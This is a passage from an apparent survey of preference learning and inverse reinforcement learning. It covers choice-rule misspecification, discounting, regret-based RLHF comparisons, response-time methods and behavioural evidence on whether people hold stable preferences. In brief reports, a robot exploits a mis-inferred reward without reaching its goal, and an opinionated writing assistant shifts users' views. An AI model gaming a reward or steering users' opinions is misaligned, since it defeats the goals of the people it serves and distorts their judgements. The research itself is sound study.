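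For the commuter, $c$ is about 0.2 if preferences can go up to 1, but 0.0025 if they can go up to 6, because her choices hardly vary at a preference near 6. The same $D$ therefore allows a squared error 80 times as large. With $w=6$ and her lapses, $D$ is 0.041 and the bound on the squared error is 33, while the actual squared error is 5.9.

The condition that $c$ be positive is called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a natural counterexample in a grid of nine squares, where going up is best if the parameter is below 4 or above 6 but not in between. The condition also fails when the data do not determine the reward. In the commuter's own town, for example, a learner can move along the line $w_f+w_v=2$ without worsening the fit, so $c$ is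 zero. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that a single reward fits best.

They then bound $D$ for particular biases. If the person uses a discount factor of $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, with $|A|$ actions and rewards no larger than $R_{\max}$, then

$$D\le\frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma-\gamma^*|.$$

The bound is proportional to the mistake, but the constant can be very large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound is 500, which is too high to be useful. Only experiments can show how large the errors typically are.

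### Simulated biases and ten players

Hong and colleagues built three grids of 32 squares, with a goal that had a reward of 3, a nearer stopping place that had a reward of 1, and lava that could trap the agent. The learner had to infer the goal's reward. On 30% of moves, the agent went in a direction it had not chosen. In one set of simulations, the agent underestimated this risk and set out for the distant goal too readily. In another, it discounted the future too heavily and settled for the nearer reward. The learner assumed that the agent had neither bias. In both sets, the error in the inferred reward rose with $D$, but less than proportionally.

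They found the same pattern in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated players misjudged how strongly the engines accelerated the craft, and others had not finished learning the game.

*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) also studies demonstrators who are still learning, in 150 simulations for each type of error. When the algorithm inferring preferences wrongly assumed that the demonstrator had already mastered the task, its inferences improved as the demonstrator did. This supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them.

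For a test with people, Hong and colleagues collected games of Lunar Lander from ten players. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players' combined behaviour and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play in different proportions. The error in the inferred position of the landing pad shrank as the model got closer to the human policy.

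The error fell without sudden jumps over this series, which is more informative than its small final value. The final error had to be small because the last model was the policy that had generated the data. But in each of these experiments the learner had to infer only one number, and the data determined it. The experiments don't test what happens when a slightly wrong choice rule is used to infer a reward with hundreds of free values.

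A demonstrator's bias can even help a learner that knows about it. Hong and colleagues cite work by Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan in which a learner that knew the demonstrator's type of irrationality sometimes inferred the reward better than it could have from a perfect demonstrator.

### Deviations that the standard rules tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do not assume that a single reward fits best. They call a choice rule robust to a deviation if every reward function the learner might infer is equivalent to the true one. Equivalence can mean that the two rewards have the same best plans, or, more strictly, that they rank all plans in the same order. The results differ between the rules:

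| Rule the learner assumes | Best plans are still correct if | Ranking of all plans is still correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimisation | No deviation occurs | Never, even without a deviation |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only the noise level differs |
| Softmax | No simple description exists | Only the noise level differs |

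Unlike perfect optimisation, which allows for no error, the Boltzmann-rational rule tolerates many patterns of error. An inattentive commuter's occasional random choices, for example, would not harm the choice of a best plan.

This tolerance is less useful than it seems. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality concludes that the best action in each state is the one the person takes most often, so an assistant could follow the same plan by counting actions, without inferring a reward. The guarantee also does not cover the people who most need help, such as a smoker who usually lights up although he would rather not.

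### Why a wrong discount factor can be so harmful

A mistake in the noise level does little harm because it only scales all the inferred rewards by the same factor. But Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that an arbitrarily small mistake in the discount factor or the transition probabilities can leave the inferred reward very far from the true one.

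Skalse and Abate first needed a suitable measure of distance between reward functions. Hong and colleagues used the ordinary distance between parameters, which can mislead. A reward function $R$ and its multiple $100R$ rank all plans alike but are far apart, while $0.01R$ and $-0.01R$ are close together but rank all plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore replace each reward function with the smallest one that differs from it only by potential shaping and redistribution. They scale the result to length 1 and take half the distance between two such results. On this scale, 0 means the same ranking of plans and 1 means the opposite ranking. Any reward function that ranks some plans above others is 0.5 away from one that ranks all plans equally.

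If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, the theorem rules out any guarantee better than 0.5. This holds for every choice rule that leaves potential shaping undetectable, including all three in the table, in every environment where actions make a difference.

For example, the student who works in the library or at home has a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. As before, the observer may choose any worth $v$ for each place. Suppose it picks −100 for the library and 0 for home. The resulting reward function subtracts 100 for each hour that starts in the library and adds 89 whenever the next hour will start there. At a discount factor of 0.89, these terms cancel, and the reward function fits her behaviour perfectly. At her real discount factor, it would have to add 90 for the terms to cancel. An assistant that plans with 0.9 therefore counts every arrival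 in the library as a loss of 1, and sends her home when she would be better off in the library. If the assistant also plans with 0.89, the terms cancel and it makes the right choice.

An observer could avoid this problem by setting both values of $v$ to zero. The resulting reward fits under every discount factor but, as the closed-road example showed, only reproduces her old behaviour. Data that determine $v$ would be better. If the observer also uses her choices after the closure, the mistaken discount factor of 0.89 raises the inferred advantage of an hour staying in the library over an hour staying at home only from 0.57 to 0.58.

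So a small error in the choice rule does harm mainly because many reward functions fit the same data. Hong and colleagues assume there is no such ambiguity and can bound the resulting error, while Skalse and Abate allow for it and find that no bound exists. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions might help, as long as the true one is still included.

Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem through redistribution. Suppose the motorway is clear half the time, but the observer thinks it is clear 51% of the time and infers an average reward of 2 for taking it. Rewards of 492 for a clear run and −508 for a jam would give that average. At the true probability of 50%, the same rewards average −8, so the driver appears to dislike the motorway.

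A further theorem shows that, for every continuous choice rule, including softmax, two arbitrarily similar policies can lead to reward functions with almost opposite rankings. A commuter who takes the flat road on 50.1% of mornings seems to prefer it, while one who takes it on 49.9% seems to prefer the other. This result depends partly on the measure, which ignores how strong a preference is. At $\lambda=1$, the two preferences are 0.004 and −0.004, and either commuter would be almost no worse off on the wrong road. If a commuter's choices are very noisy, however, such a small difference in how often she takes each road may be the only sign of a preference she cares about.

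The discount factor is hard to know exactly. Skalse and Abate note that measurements of how people discount the future have produced a wide range of values. Many people may not have a single discount factor.

### People who change their minds as time passes

Under the usual *exponential* discounting, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which gives a reward $t$ steps away the weight $1/(1+kt)$, better fits the results of studies of people and animals. With $k=1$, a reward one step away has a weight of a half, and one two steps away has a weight of a third.

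Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. The plan is to buy a membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). Before she buys, the plan is worth $-1-16/2+30/3=1$, so it looks worthwhile. Once she has bought it, exercising now and benefiting later is worth $-16+30/2=-1$, so she would rather go home.

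Her behaviour depends on how she handles this conflict. A *resolute* person sticks to the original plan and exercises. A *naive* person buys the membership and then goes home. A *sophisticated* person foresees that she will not exercise and never joins. All three have the same reward function and the same discounting, so an observer who knows both can still choose the wrong rule. An observer who assumes exponential discounting might conclude that the naive person enjoys buying memberships.

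Even the correct choice rule may not be enough to identify the person's rewards. Suppose the observer knows that she is naive and that $k=1$. Her choices fit the rewards above, but they fit equally well if buying has a reward of 1, exercising −2 and the benefits 2. In both cases, joining looks better to her than not joining by 1, and exercising looks worse than going home by 1, so her behaviour is identical even if she chooses by softmax. An assistant meant to help her act consistently, with an exponential discount factor of 0.9, should get her to exercise under the first reward function but let her go home under the second.

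Skalse and Abate prove that such pairs exist for every true reward function in nearly every environment where all courses of action end within a fixed number of steps. The exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches the discount factor the assistant uses. With the softmax agents of the earlier theorems, a learner could always find the best plan for the environment where it had observed them. The behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically may not contain that information, and we would often want an assistant to serve their long-term plans rather than their momentary reversals. Skalse and Abate leave open how much worse the inference becomes if the learner also assumes the wrong form of discounting.

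### Learning the choice rule from known rewards

If no assumed rule is safe, a learner might estimate the rule from cases in which it already knows the reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) describes an early attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues in 2019. Shah and colleagues trained a planning network on reward functions paired with the resulting policies, to predict how an agent with a given reward would behave. To interpret a new agent, they adjusted the reward until the predicted policy matched the observed one. The method needed the agent's complete policy and worked only with a finite number of states. In a second version, the learner had no known rewards and assumed instead that the agents were close to optimal. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult, which is consistent with the impossibility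 theorem.

Schwarzer and colleagues omit the choice rule. They train a network to predict the reward of any state directly from a few recorded movements. As the training data grow, the network's estimate approaches the average reward across all the people who might have behaved that way. The proof assumes that the network can represent this average, that the training states cover every possible state, that the new person comes from the same population as the training examples, and that rewards change continuously from state to state. The researchers deliberately violated this last condition in their experiments by adding a sudden bonus for success.

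An average is the best guess for someone about whom nothing else is known, but it may not describe that person. Suppose that 60% of the people in the training population who behave like the commuter have weights of (2, 0) and 40% have (0, 2). Her behaviour doesn't show which weights she has, so the network will assign her the average, (1.2, 0.8), whatever her own weights are.

In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to reach a hidden goal or carry an object to one. In some demonstrations, the hand only gestured towards the goal, and in the hardest ones it drew a circle around a wrong position that depended systematically on the right one. Schwarzer and colleagues trained the network on up to 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each. They then trained a robot on the inferred reward and scored how close it, or the object it had to carry, stayed to the goal. A score of 1 means at the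 goal throughout, and 0 means no closer than at the start.

| Task and demonstrations | Labelled states | Inferred reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying, gestures | 12.8 million | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Reaching, circles | 12.8 million | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Reaching, circles | 8,000 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Carrying, circles | 12.8 million | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Carrying, circles | 8,000 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

Three standard imitation methods scored zero or less on each of these tasks. They had no labelled rewards and treated the demonstrations as correct, so the comparison shows how much the labels help rather than which algorithm is better. Schwarzer and colleagues report that if the labelled states missed regions the robot could visit, the network sometimes inferred a reward that the robot could exploit without achieving the goal.

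With people, the difficulty is obtaining pairs of behaviour and reward. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest asking people to pursue a reward set by the experimenter. A network trained on such data would learn how people pursue assigned goals. It would infer their own goals correctly only if they make the same kinds of mistake when pursuing those, and someone who is patient in a paid task may be impulsive at home.

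When people's goals are implicit or involve trade-offs, Schwarzer and colleagues propose recording everyday behaviour and having people label the goals, or estimating the rewards from speech and facial expressions. But labels are also behaviour, and treating them as the true reward is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If labellers record that the smoker wants a cigarette whenever he lights one, the network will learn to produce the same label.

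### What a simulated person leaves out

Programs generated all the demonstrations in *Supervised Reward Inference* and nearly all the behaviour in the other studies. Researchers had written a reward function into each program. These simulations can test whether a method recovers a reward function that exists, but not whether people have one. If people form preferences only when someone asks about them, there is no earlier reward function to compare the inferred one with.

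The simulated errors were also simple. Hong and colleagues usually produced a biased agent by changing one number, such as the risk of a slip, and left the rest of the learner's model correct. Real people may misjudge risks, discount hyperbolically and lose concentration all at once. Skalse and Abate cite Orsini and colleagues (2021), who found detectable differences between human data and data generated with the standard choice rules.

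In a simulation, a researcher can calculate how wrong the learner's rule is. This is much harder for a real person, because $D$ compares the person's behaviour with the model's predictions under the *true* reward, which the researcher doesn't know. Checking the model's fit under the inferred reward can't replace this comparison, because a model with the wrong rule can still fit the behaviour. For example, the inattentive commuter with a preference of 6 takes the better road on 97.3% of trips, and a softmax model with a preference of 3.57 predicts the same rate.

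## Experiments with people

Experimenters can teach participants a goal, or pay them to pursue it, and then compare the reward function recovered from their answers with the one they were supposed to use. This tests the assumed choice rule on real human judgements, but only for assigned goals.

### Summed reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, used this design to study how people compare two short clips of behaviour. Most work on RLHF assumes that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to prefer the larger total. Knox and colleagues proposed that people instead judge how good the decisions were.

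Online workers learned to steer a delivery van around a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned \$50, and hitting a sheep lost \$50. Each move cost \$1 on ordinary road and \$2 on brick, while coins added \$1 and roadblocks subtracted \$1. After some practice, each participant compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

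The *regret* of a clip is the amount by which its moves fall short of the best possible ones. If $V(s)$ is the most the van can still earn from square $s$, and moves have certain results, then

$$\text{regret} = V(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V(\text{end})\big).$$

Suppose the van is six moves from its destination, the next three squares are brick, and no other route earns a higher total reward. In clip A it crosses the brick, for a reward of −6. In clip B it drives three squares the wrong way on ordinary road, for a reward of −3. Under a Bradley-Terry model, someone who judges by summed reward will prefer clip B 95% of the time. Someone who judges by regret will prefer clip A 99.8% of the time. The most the van could earn from its starting point was 42, and it can still finish with that total after clip A, so clip A has a regret of 0. Clip B has a regret of 6 because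 it wastes three moves out and three moves back.

Knox and colleagues gave both models the reward that participants had learned and scored them by the average negative logarithm of the probability they assigned to each answer. Guessing scores 0.69, summed reward scored 0.62 and regret scored 0.57, where lower is better. Roughly speaking, the models gave a typical answer a probability of 54% and 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret fits better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained, even with the true reward in hand. (Part of the reason is that participants could answer "same", and no model can score below 0.69 on those answers.)

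The researchers then hid the reward and tried to learn it from the answers. With 181 or more answers, both models always produced near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model succeeded more often. The comparison favoured the summed-reward model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of answers only to help it. Without that batch, the summed-reward model produced worse driving than random moves.

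### What the regret theorem proves

Knox and colleagues also prove that regret-based answers identify the reward in a limited sense. Suppose people compare every pair of clips of a given length infinitely often, favour the clip with lower regret more than half the time, and split evenly when the regrets are equal. Any reward function and discount factor that fit these answers perfectly then have the same best plans as the true ones. This is because a clip has zero regret exactly when all its moves are optimal, so the top-ranked clips show which moves are best in every state. The result holds even if people never make mistakes.

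Answers based on summed reward do not always have this property, and Knox and colleagues give three cases where it fails:

- People never make mistakes. Their answers then reveal only the order of the outcomes, which, as with the noiseless comparisons of runs earlier, is not enough to choose between gambles.
- The task can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every step does not affect comparisons between clips of equal length. Yet it turns a cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the best plan is to avoid the destination forever.
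- Each clip contains a single step. The answers then contain no information about the discount factor.

The theorem is limited because regret-based answers leave potential shaping undetermined, as a softmax agent's actions do. Shaping lowers $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ by the same amount, so it never changes a clip's regret. The recovered reward can therefore fail when the roads change. Noisy answers based on summed reward would give more information about the reward itself.

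The theorem also assumes that people can already recognise the best moves. Knox and colleagues deliberately made these moves hard to find, so their participants must sometimes have failed to recognise them. Such failures would be more common in tasks where people need a machine's help because they do not know what to do.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

When a preference model does not fit people, researchers can look for a better model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried the second in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery task. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or regret and taught others to calculate it. For a third group, they changed only the question, replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage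 judging by summed reward, or with "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judging by regret.

| Intervention | People per group | Closer to summed reward? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the figure | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, same task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Training, then a new task | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
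| Rewording the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Slightly, not significant |

The statistical tests treat each answer as a separate observation, although in the smaller groups several hundred answers came from nine or ten people. If one person's answers resemble each other, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

Training in regret may have failed to carry over to a new task because it tired people out, and these participants reported more trouble concentrating than those trained to sum rewards. There was also less room for improvement, because even without training, people's answers fitted the regret model better than the trained participants' answers fitted the summed-reward model.

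Answers that fitted the model better usually produced better learned rewards. The exception was the group trained to sum rewards in the original task, whose answers led to worse driving than those of untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the gaps in identifiability described above, and an earlier version of their paper reports that adding more comparisons improved the results. So even when people were trained to follow the assumed choice rule, the comparisons still had to contain the missing information.

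Rewording the question can have unintended effects. In a version of the task where tunnels sent the van to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider the expected outcome. Instead, the answers moved significantly towards the regret model.

Everyone in this experiment had learned the same reward, and the interventions changed only how people used it to express a preference. None of these ways of answering is wrong in itself. Someone can sincerely say that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and also that buying a ticket is a bad decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use this example to argue that a learner could benefit from both kinds of answer. Asking a clear question makes it possible to know which kind the learner is getting.

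Nobody can make this check when people judge by their own goals. Suppose a company trains its annotators to reward caution, and their ratings then fit its model better. The better fit doesn't show whether the training helped them express a taste they already had or led them to apply the company's standard in place of their own. The company could learn more by observing which responses the annotators choose for their own use some weeks later.

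### How long people take to choose

An experimenter can also keep the same question and record more about each answer, such as how long it took. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than when the options are nearly equal. Experiments have found this in judgements ranging from which of two numbers is larger to which of two colours is nicer. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) builds on this pattern.

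The standard explanation is the *drift-diffusion model*. A person accumulates noisy evidence, which drifts towards the better option at a rate $v$, the difference in reward between the options. The person chooses when the total reaches a boundary at $b$ or $-b$. This gives

$$P(\text{better option})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}},\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{b\tanh(bv)}{v}.$$

The choices alone follow the Bradley-Terry formula. For $b=1$, the model predicts:

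| Difference in reward | Better option chosen | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Almost 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 |
| 6 | 99.9994% | 0.17 |

An observer who sees only choices can hardly distinguish a reward difference of 3 between two options from one of 6, but people take half as long to choose when the difference is 6. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that the variance of the estimated reward grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when response times are not used, and far more slowly when they are. For a single pair of options, their formulas imply that an observer without response times needs nearly twice as many answers as one with them when the difference is 1, and about 34 times as many when it is 3. They tested the method only on synthetic and semi-synthetic data.

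Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to infer preferences without relying on the drift-diffusion model. Suppose a woman walks to work on the 60% of mornings that are dry and takes the bus on the 40% when it rains. If walking is better by 1 on dry days and the bus is better by 4 on rainy days, then the bus is better by 1 on average, even though her choices alone suggest that she prefers walking. Her response times would reveal this pattern, because she would choose the bus quickly and hesitate before walking.

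In general, let $p$ be the share of choices in which a person picks $x$ over $y$, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of each kind of choice made within time $t$. The theorem says that if

$$p\,F_x(t)\ \ge\ (1-p)\,F_y(t)\quad\text{for every } t,$$

then the average utility of $x$ is at least as high as that of $y$. To see why, let $D$ be the advantage of $x$ at the moment of choice. If larger advantages always mean faster choices, the person picks $x$ within time $t$ exactly when $D$ is above some threshold $d$, and picks $y$ within time $t$ exactly when $D$ is below $-d$. The condition then says that advantages for $x$ of any given size are at least as common as equally large advantages for $y$. Since

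$$E[D]=\int_0^\infty \big(P(D>d)-P(D<-d)\big)\,\mathrm{d}d,$$

the average advantage of $x$ cannot be negative.

If the noise is symmetric, response times can also rank two options that someone has never compared. Suppose she usually picks $z$ over both $x$ and $y$. For each pair, the analyst finds the time within which she made the fastest $(1-p)/p$ of her choices of $z$, where $p$ is the proportion of the time she picks $z$ from that pair. If she picks $z$ 80% of the time, this is the fastest quarter. If this time is longer against $x$ than against $y$, then $x$ is closer to $z$ in value, so she prefers $x$ to $y$. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that average or median times can't replace this percentile.

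These theorems replace a detailed assumption about noise with a weaker one about time, that people choose faster when more is at stake and that this relationship is the same for both options. This is still an assumption about the choice rule. A person who always rushed to pick what she hated most would leave the same record as one who always rushed to pick what she liked most, so Mindermann and Armstrong's argument still applies to response times.

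Response times also help when answers come from many people. In the earlier example, 70% of a population preferred A by 1 unit and 30% preferred B by 4, so A won the vote although B had the higher average reward. Under the drift-diffusion model, votes for B would take about 29% less time on average than votes for A. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that an analyst can recover the average preference from choices and response times, even if everyone is anonymous and answers only once. Everyone must have the same boundary $b$, which the method estimates mainly from the fastest responses, and in practice those may include accidental clicks.

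They tested the method on 13,793 choices in which 98 people decided between a smaller payment now and \$10 later. They tried to recover the average weights people gave to money and delay from up to 5,000 anonymous choices. The estimate from choices alone pointed about 6.5° away from the target, and adding response times reduced the error to about 3.6°. Both errors are small, and the target itself came from fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices, so the test does not show which estimate is closer to what people wanted. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves a related result for models that must adapt to a new type of person from example answers. Choices alone are not enough for every possible reward, but choices with response times are, again assuming the drift-diffusion model.

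Results are less encouraging for language models. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared pairs of written responses. They ranked each annotator's comparisons separately by speed, so that a slow reader would not seem to have weak preferences. Response times didn't help, but the annotators were also answering other questions about each pair, which may have hidden the effect. Agreement between the four annotators of each pair was a better sign of how strong a preference was, and raised the score on a separate test by 3.0 percentage points. The annotators' own statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised it by only 0.6 points, which could have been chance.

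### Do people meet the theorems' conditions?

#### A stable reward

The theorems that combine several environments require the person to have the same reward in each. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), by the economists David Grether and Charles Plott, strictly tests this requirement. Psychologists had reported that people often choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the bet they rejected. Grether and Plott expected the effect to disappear with real money and careful controls.

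In one experiment, participants playing for real money compared pairs of bets. One bet offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning \$4, and another offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning \$16. Both carried a small loss otherwise and were worth about \$3.85 on average. When participants chose the safer bet in a pair, they asked a higher price for the riskier one about 70% of the time. When they chose the riskier bet, they asked a higher price for the safer one only about 13% of the time. Random errors of equal size in both tasks would not easily produce such a lopsided pattern. No single reward function with simple noise explains both the choices and the prices.

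The way options are described also affects what people choose. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people about a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were to save 200 for certain or take a one-third chance of saving everyone, 72% chose certainty. When they described the same options to a second group in terms of deaths, only 22% did. A softmax learner with $\lambda=1$ would infer from the first group that certainty is better by 0.9, and from the second that it is worse by 1.3. The Many Labs project repeated the study in 2014 with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples and found the effect again, at about half its original size.

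#### Independent observations

Most of the sample-size bounds assume that one answer does not affect the next. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue tested this in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016), using about 150,000 decisions by American asylum judges. The order in which cases reached a judge had little to do with their merits, yet judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse an applicant if they had just accepted one. The researchers found the same tendency in loan officers and baseball umpires. An observer who notices this pattern can include the previous decision in the state, but this adds more unknowns to the model.

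#### A known choice rule

Knox and colleagues show that the usual rule can fit worse than an alternative. An analyst's assumptions about noise can also determine which preferences the analyst finds. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a study by David Buschena and David Zilberman (2000), in which the same choices between gambles supported different theories. Expected utility theory did worse than its rivals when Buschena and Zilberman assumed equally large noise in every choice, but no rival improved on it when they let the size of the noise vary.

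Some of the "noise" in people's choices may be deliberate. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2017), Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva asked people the same questions three times in a row, after telling them about the repetition. Still, 71% gave different answers to at least one question. Forgetting or changing tastes can hardly explain this, and some participants paid to have a coin decide. A learner that treats this behaviour as error will miss a preference for variety or hedging.

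#### Options that people notice

Choice rules usually assume that a person considers every available option. Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin tested this assumption in *Search and Satisficing* (2011) by having participants choose among sums of money, each written out as an addition and subtraction problem. Participants received the amount they picked. They missed the best option about 7% of the time with ten options and short problems, and about 65% of the time with forty options and longer problems. Nobody prefers less money here, but a learner that assumed they had considered every option would infer that money matters much less to people when there are more options.

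Many participants seemed to search until they found an amount that was good enough, so they may never have looked at some of the options they didn't choose. *Revealed Attention* (2012) by Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay shows how to recover some preferences anyway. Suppose someone picks tea from a menu but switches to coffee when juice is removed. Assuming that removing an unnoticed option never changes which others a person notices, she must have noticed the juice and preferred tea to it. If removing the juice doesn't change her choice, the analyst learns nothing about how she ranks it.

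#### No influence from the learner

The theorems also treat the learner as a passive observer. In *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making* (2024), Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool had people respond to offers to divide a sum of money. If they rejected an offer, neither side got anything. Participants who knew that their answers would train an AI to make offers rejected unfair offers more often than the others did. This happened in five experiments, and the change persisted when participants later repeated the task without training an AI. The participants who trained the AI expressed what they wanted it to learn, which may differ from what they would otherwise have accepted.

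A system can also change the opinions it is trying to learn. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards. If an assistant learned from such users, some of the preferences it recovered would come from its own earlier suggestions.

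### Is there a single preference to recover?

Psychologists such as Paul Slovic concluded from preference reversals and framing effects that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Setting a price on a bet draws attention to the amount of money, while choosing between bets draws attention to the chance of winning. On this view, people construct the price and the choice separately and aren't giving distorted reports of an existing preference, so there is no reward function behind both for a learner to find.

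Constructed preferences can still be orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked people how much they would need to be paid to listen to an unpleasant noise. Those who had first considered an offer of 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with about 40 for those who had considered 10 cents. But everyone wanted more for longer noises. A learner could recover how people ranked the noises but not what silence was worth to them. (When Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in 2014, they found a weaker effect of the first offer.)

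Other researchers argue that people have stable preferences but need practice to act on them. Plott calls this the discovered preference hypothesis. It predicts that inconsistencies shrink with experience. James Cox and David Grether reported in 1996 that preference reversals became much rarer after several rounds of trading in a market with real incentives. This result also fits the view that people construct their preferences, since they could learn a consistent way of answering from the market.

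Telling whether choosing changes preferences or only reveals them is itself an identification problem. For fifty years, psychologists had found that people who chose between two items they had rated equally later rated the chosen item higher and the rejected one lower, and had concluded that choosing changes preferences. M. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that stable preferences would produce the same result. If ratings are noisy, a person may like one of two equally rated items more. She will probably choose that one, and her next ratings will probably be closer to how much she really likes each item.

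To separate the explanations, an experimenter needs choices that contain no information about existing preferences. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations without seeing which was which. Participants later gave higher ratings to the places they believed they had chosen, but not to places a computer had picked for them. So choosing can change preferences to some extent, although the experiment does not show that people had no preferences beforehand. Stable preferences seem most plausible for familiar choices with clear feedback, such as a daily route to work, and least plausible for unfamiliar ones, such as comparing two long answers on a subject the annotator has never thought about.

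In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues argue that it might be wrong for a machine to serve even a stable and fully recovered preference. A ranking of options omits the values and reasons behind it. Two people may both decline a well-paid job, one out of loyalty and the other out of fear, and a reward function fitted to their choices could not capture the difference. Some values may also be incommensurable, in which case a person has no complete ranking to recover. Expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable, and rational people need not follow it. They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

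A defender of preference learning can answer that preferences may already include these reasons. The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a preference as a comparison that takes into account everything the person considers relevant. The loyal employee and the fearful one would then differ in other choices, such as whether to accept a job that is safe but disloyal. The defender can add that negotiation also depends on what people say they want, and that framing and question order can affect their answers. An assistant that follows an agreed standard of helpfulness also still has to find out what each user wants help with.

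This reply does not address incommensurable values, because observing more choices cannot complete a ranking that a person does not have. But it does show that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal changes the purpose of preference learning more than it removes the need for it. An assistant with a defined role, such as planning routes, still needs to know which routes a traveller prefers, but not how she would weigh every good in her life against every other.

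## Preference datasets and reward models: how many dimensions people's judgements show

Recovering preferences takes as many independent equations as there are unknown weights, so it would be much easier if human preferences had few dimensions. A few numbers about a person would then predict the rest of their judgements. Several research teams have looked for such numbers in large collections of comparisons and ratings.

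### The argument for a bottleneck

*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an online post from 2026, argues that machines can learn human values only because evolution compressed human motivation. A tiny genetic change can adjust one part of behaviour only if motivation passes through a few narrow channels. On this view, contradictions in what people want are a hopeful sign, because they are the expected result of compression that loses information.

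The author supports this with Abbeel and Ng's bound on how many demonstrations are enough to match an expert, which is far lower for ten features than for 1,000. But the tighter version described earlier grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so going from ten features to 1,000 less than doubles it.

The case for a bottleneck is stronger when the aim is to recover the weights. Even then, the learner has to know which ten quantities matter. If each is an unknown mixture of 1,000 features, the learner must first find the mixtures, which it could do by pooling data from many people. The author accepts that a learner could still fail to find this structure.

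The post also proposes a test. If people's judgements depend on about ten numbers, predictions should improve quickly with the first comparisons and level off at around 150. The author is confident of the direction of the argument but not of the figures.

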